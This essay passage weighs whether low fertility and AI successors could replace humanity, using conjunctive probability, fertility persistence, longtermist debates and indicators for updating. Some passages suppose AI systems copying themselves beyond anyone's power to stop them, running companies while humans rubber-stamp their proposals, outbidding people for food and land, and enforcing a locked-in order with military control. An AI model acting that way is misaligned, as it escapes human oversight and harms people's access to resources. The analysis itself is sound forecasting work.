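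Estimates of the total Neanderthal population range from 5,000 to 150,000, according to *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (2025). Even the highest is only the size of one modern town, and Neanderthals lived in scattered bands across a continent. Humans now live in almost every environment on land, and *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to reach virtually all of them to cause extinction. Low fertility would have to spread just as widely, among Amish farmers as well as in Seoul. People also count births now, so they can notice a decline centuries before it becomes dangerous, whereas Neanderthals could not have known that each generation was 0.7 per cent smaller than the last.

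Neanderthals are a better precedent for a population that has already become small. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that arriving modern humans may have harmed Neanderthals without competing for food, by settling between their groups and cutting them off from each other. If humanity ever shrank to a few thousand people in separate settlements, a growing successor population could do the same without hostility.

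### Five steps at 70 per cent

Van der Erve's full prediction depends on five steps, from AI not raising births to successors taking humanity's place. If each has a 70 per cent chance, the chance that all five happen is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 17%

A scenario that requires several conditions to hold together can be unlikely even if each condition is likely. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model of such a scenario "conjunctive." The scenario can be no more probable than its least probable condition.

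The multiplication is valid only if each figure is the chance of a step in a world where all the earlier steps have already happened. Several of the five steps are closely connected. If fertility does stay below replacement for centuries, then almost by definition no group or policy has reversed the decline, so the third step might deserve 95 per cent instead of 70. The fourth step becomes less likely, since successors who had children in the usual way would have raised fertility. Suppose it deserves 40 per cent. But if successors do appear in a nearly empty world, they will very probably take humanity's place, say with a 90 per cent chance. The result is then

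0.7 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 17%

The total is the same by coincidence, but nearly all the doubt about the last three steps now concerns whether successors will reproduce without human births.

Steps can also be correlated because they share a cause. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will transform society so thoroughly that each of the five steps has a 95 per cent chance of happening. If it doesn't, each step has a 45 per cent chance. The average for each step is still 70 per cent. But all five happen 77 per cent of the time in the first case and 2 per cent of the time in the second, so the overall chance is about 40 per cent. Multiplying the averages would give about 17 per cent.

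A sceptic can make a prediction look improbable by dividing it into more and more steps. Ten steps at 70 per cent each multiply to less than 3 per cent, and people seldom give a step 98 per cent even when that is justified. The second and third of the five steps here largely overlap, so one condition is already counted almost twice.

Multiplying along one route can also make an outcome look too unlikely because it leaves out the other routes. *Homo sapiens* could disappear because births stay low, because AI systems outbid people for food and land, because everyone's descendants change, or because people hand over on purpose. If each of these had a 10 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be

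1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

The chance that at least one of the four happens would be 10 per cent if they could only happen together, and 40 per cent if no two of them could.

However, extra routes count only if they lead to the outcome in the original statement. A deliberate handover would support the claim that humanity will have a successor, but not the claim that low births will bring one about. Someone could easily defend the broad claim with four routes and then present the result as support for the narrow one. A long list of routes can also inflate the estimated probability, just as a long list of steps can shrink it. Some futures also rule each other out, as a war that killed everyone in 2080 would make a gradual phase-out impossible.

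### Whether low fertility could last for centuries

The demographic part of the prediction depends most on whether fertility stays below replacement. A careful assessment would have to examine what keeps fertility low, what would raise it, and which of these causes would still apply in 300 years. Extending a recent trend, as Swanson and Tayman did, cannot show whether the trend will last.

Contraception, long education and careers will probably continue to keep families small. Small families may also encourage more small families. When most couples have one child, schools and maternity wards close, and people who want three children get little help from others. This resembles an Allee effect at the scale of a town. The main opposing forces are selection for people who want children, the growth of insular groups, cheaper land, and perhaps alarm once the decline is obvious.

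So far, the forces that keep fertility low have been stronger. *With a Whimper*, by Geruso and Spears, cites a forecast by Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková that gives a 90 per cent chance that world fertility will remain below replacement until 2300. But Geruso and Spears call it "silly" to extend such a decline for ever. They worry that the population could become small enough for some other disaster to wipe it out. They calculate that with 1.66 children per woman, annual births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to 20 million in 2350.

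How long low fertility lasts depends on the chance that something ends it. Suppose this chance is the same in every 30-year generation:

| Chance of a lasting reversal per generation | Chance that low fertility lasts 300 years | Chance that it lasts 600 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 11% | 1% |

We cannot yet tell from the record which row is right. None of the 27 low-fertility countries that Spears and colleagues examined had recovered after about one generation. But even if these were 27 independent tests, a reversal rate as high as 10 per cent per generation would have a 6 per cent chance of producing no reversals, so the data would not rule it out. The countries are not independent, so the data rule out even less.

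The philosopher David Thorstad gives a more general reason for doubt in *The scope of longtermism*. He criticises longtermism, roughly the view that the best choices are usually those that are best for the far future. He points out that economists who look for lasting effects of historical events find surprisingly few. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after the bombing of Japan and Vietnam, the most and least heavily bombed areas did not differ significantly in population, poverty or consumption.

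The recovery of bombed cities is a weak comparison for low fertility. People came back to Hiroshima because the bombing did not change the reasons for living there, such as its harbour. Low fertility comes from changes in how people live, and those changes are still there. The plough, one of Thorstad's exceptions, is a closer comparison. Its introduction thousands of years ago may have affected how many children people wanted and how men and women divided their work, with effects that economists can still detect. He warns that such findings are rare and disputed, but this one suggests that a technology can influence family life for a very long time.

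Thorstad's doubts about forecasting are harder to answer. Outside a few narrow scientific fields, he knows of no studies that measure how accurate forecasts are over centuries, and many professional forecasters refuse to make such long-range forecasts. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* also bases models on the idea that predictable effects are harder to achieve the further in the future they are.

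Thorstad borrows a formula from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson for how far an unreliable forecast should change one's mind:

new estimate = starting estimate + D × (forecast − starting estimate)

D = 1 / (1 + variance of forecast errors / variance of the starting estimate)

Suppose a demographer forecasts 1.2 children per woman for 2300, and the variance of the forecast's errors is three times that of the starting estimate. D, the weight given to the forecast, is then a quarter. One person starts from 2.1, because a species that has lasted 300,000 years must have averaged close to replacement, and should now expect 1.88. Another starts from 1.7, because no earlier society had modern contraception, and should now expect 1.58. The forecast lowers both estimates but only narrows the gap between them from 0.4 to 0.3.

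### If AI makes some choices permanent

All of this assumes that the future will keep changing much as the past did. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped develop longtermism, disputes that in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He compares history to a roulette ball, which bounces unpredictably but always ends up in one slot. Rulers have so far failed to lock in the future because they die, they cannot choose their successors' values, and later officials reinterpret their laws. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove all three obstacles.

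A dominant government could, for example, train an AI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies of it in many places. If the AI drifted from its purpose over the centuries, the government could restart an original copy to check it. People might also design their children's preferences or stop ageing. Even a weak government could begin the process by using ten secure years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40.

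Robin Hanson doubts that values will become permanent. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to an earlier version of the argument, he writes that only one of MacAskill's scenarios seems remotely able to produce permanent values. In that scenario a single AI improves so quickly that it overpowers everyone else, and Hanson does not expect this to happen. He adds that any power on Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. But a phase-out needs stability for only a few centuries, which is much easier to achieve than permanence, and the Catholic Church has kept many of its rules for longer than that without AI.

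Lock-in would make a phase-out more likely only if the permanent values favoured it. A government that could choose children's preferences could make them want large families. An AI ordered to protect *Homo sapiens* could follow that order for as long as an AI ordered to replace the species. Until values are locked in, the possibility of lock-in should make forecasts for 2600 less certain, whether they are of phase-out or survival.

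An end to ageing, which MacAskill expects AI to make possible, could also keep the population large even if fertility never recovered. If every woman had one child and nobody died, each generation would be half the size of the last, but the earlier generations would still be alive. Generations of 4 billion, 2 billion, 1 billion and so on would add up to almost 8 billion people. Accidents would reduce that total only over thousands of years.

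If AI changes work, ageing and reproduction within decades, birth rates recorded before those changes are weak evidence about the centuries that follow. Someone who predicts that AI will replace humanity has to expect changes of roughly this size, so they cannot also assume that the family habits of 2026 will stay the same until 2600.

### What would change the estimate

An observation is useful if it is much more or much less likely when the prediction is true than when it is false. Suppose someone gives the prediction a 10 per cent chance and then sees something that is three times as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, so the probability becomes 25 per cent. Another year of falling births would hardly change the probability, because nearly everyone already expects that, whether or not they believe the prediction.

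The following thresholds are matters of judgement, but they concern the points on which the prediction depends.

| Indicator | Would raise the probability | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed family size | Women born in 2000 average fewer than 1.5 children worldwide | A large country that fell below 1.9 returns to 2.1 for ten successive years of birth |
| High-fertility groups | Each Amish and Haredi generation is smaller than the last | Either group is still growing by half per generation in 2060 |
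| Heritable augmentation | More than 1% of a large country's newborns carry added genes, and under 1% of carriers have children with anyone else | Carriers and other people have children together freely |
| Independent AI systems | One pays its own costs and copies itself for a year, and no one can stop it | Authorities find and close every such system within weeks |
| Access to necessities | The share of people who cannot afford enough food rises for ten years while the world economy grows | That share keeps falling as AI takes over more work |

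Postponed births do not distort completed family size, but the figure for women born in 2000 will not be known until about 2050. A return to 2.1 children per woman in a large country would be especially informative because it would be the first. Requiring the return to hold for women born in each of ten successive years would help to exclude a brief baby boom.

*High-fertility groups* can keep growing even if their families become smaller. If Haredi women have an average of 4.3 children, as the Taub Center projects, 73 per cent of those children would need to stay in the community for it to grow by half each generation. At that rate, 1.45 million people would become a billion in just under 500 years. If both groups began to shrink, the best current examples of groups resisting low fertility would have failed, although others might appear.

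An assessment of *heritable augmentation* would need to consider who has children with whom more than how common the augmentation is. If 30 per cent of a country's newborns carried added genes and later had children freely with the rest of the population, they would be changing one species together. A smaller group whose members had children only with each other would be better evidence of a separate lineage. Rainey also imagines families handing down AI systems, and the equivalent test is how much of each family's system stays distinctive. At least half of the distinctive part would survive a 30-year generation only if updates overwrote no more than about 2.3 per cent of what remained each year.

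Legal ownership could be a misleading sign of whether AI systems control resources. A company can already own land and sign contracts, and an AI system could run one while its human directors approved whatever it proposed. The better test is whether anyone could still dismiss the system, freeze its accounts and delete its copies. If no one could, that would be evidence that people had lost control, but it would not show that they were dying out. Showing that would also require evidence that people were losing access to food, land and energy, or were having too few children to replace themselves over many generations.
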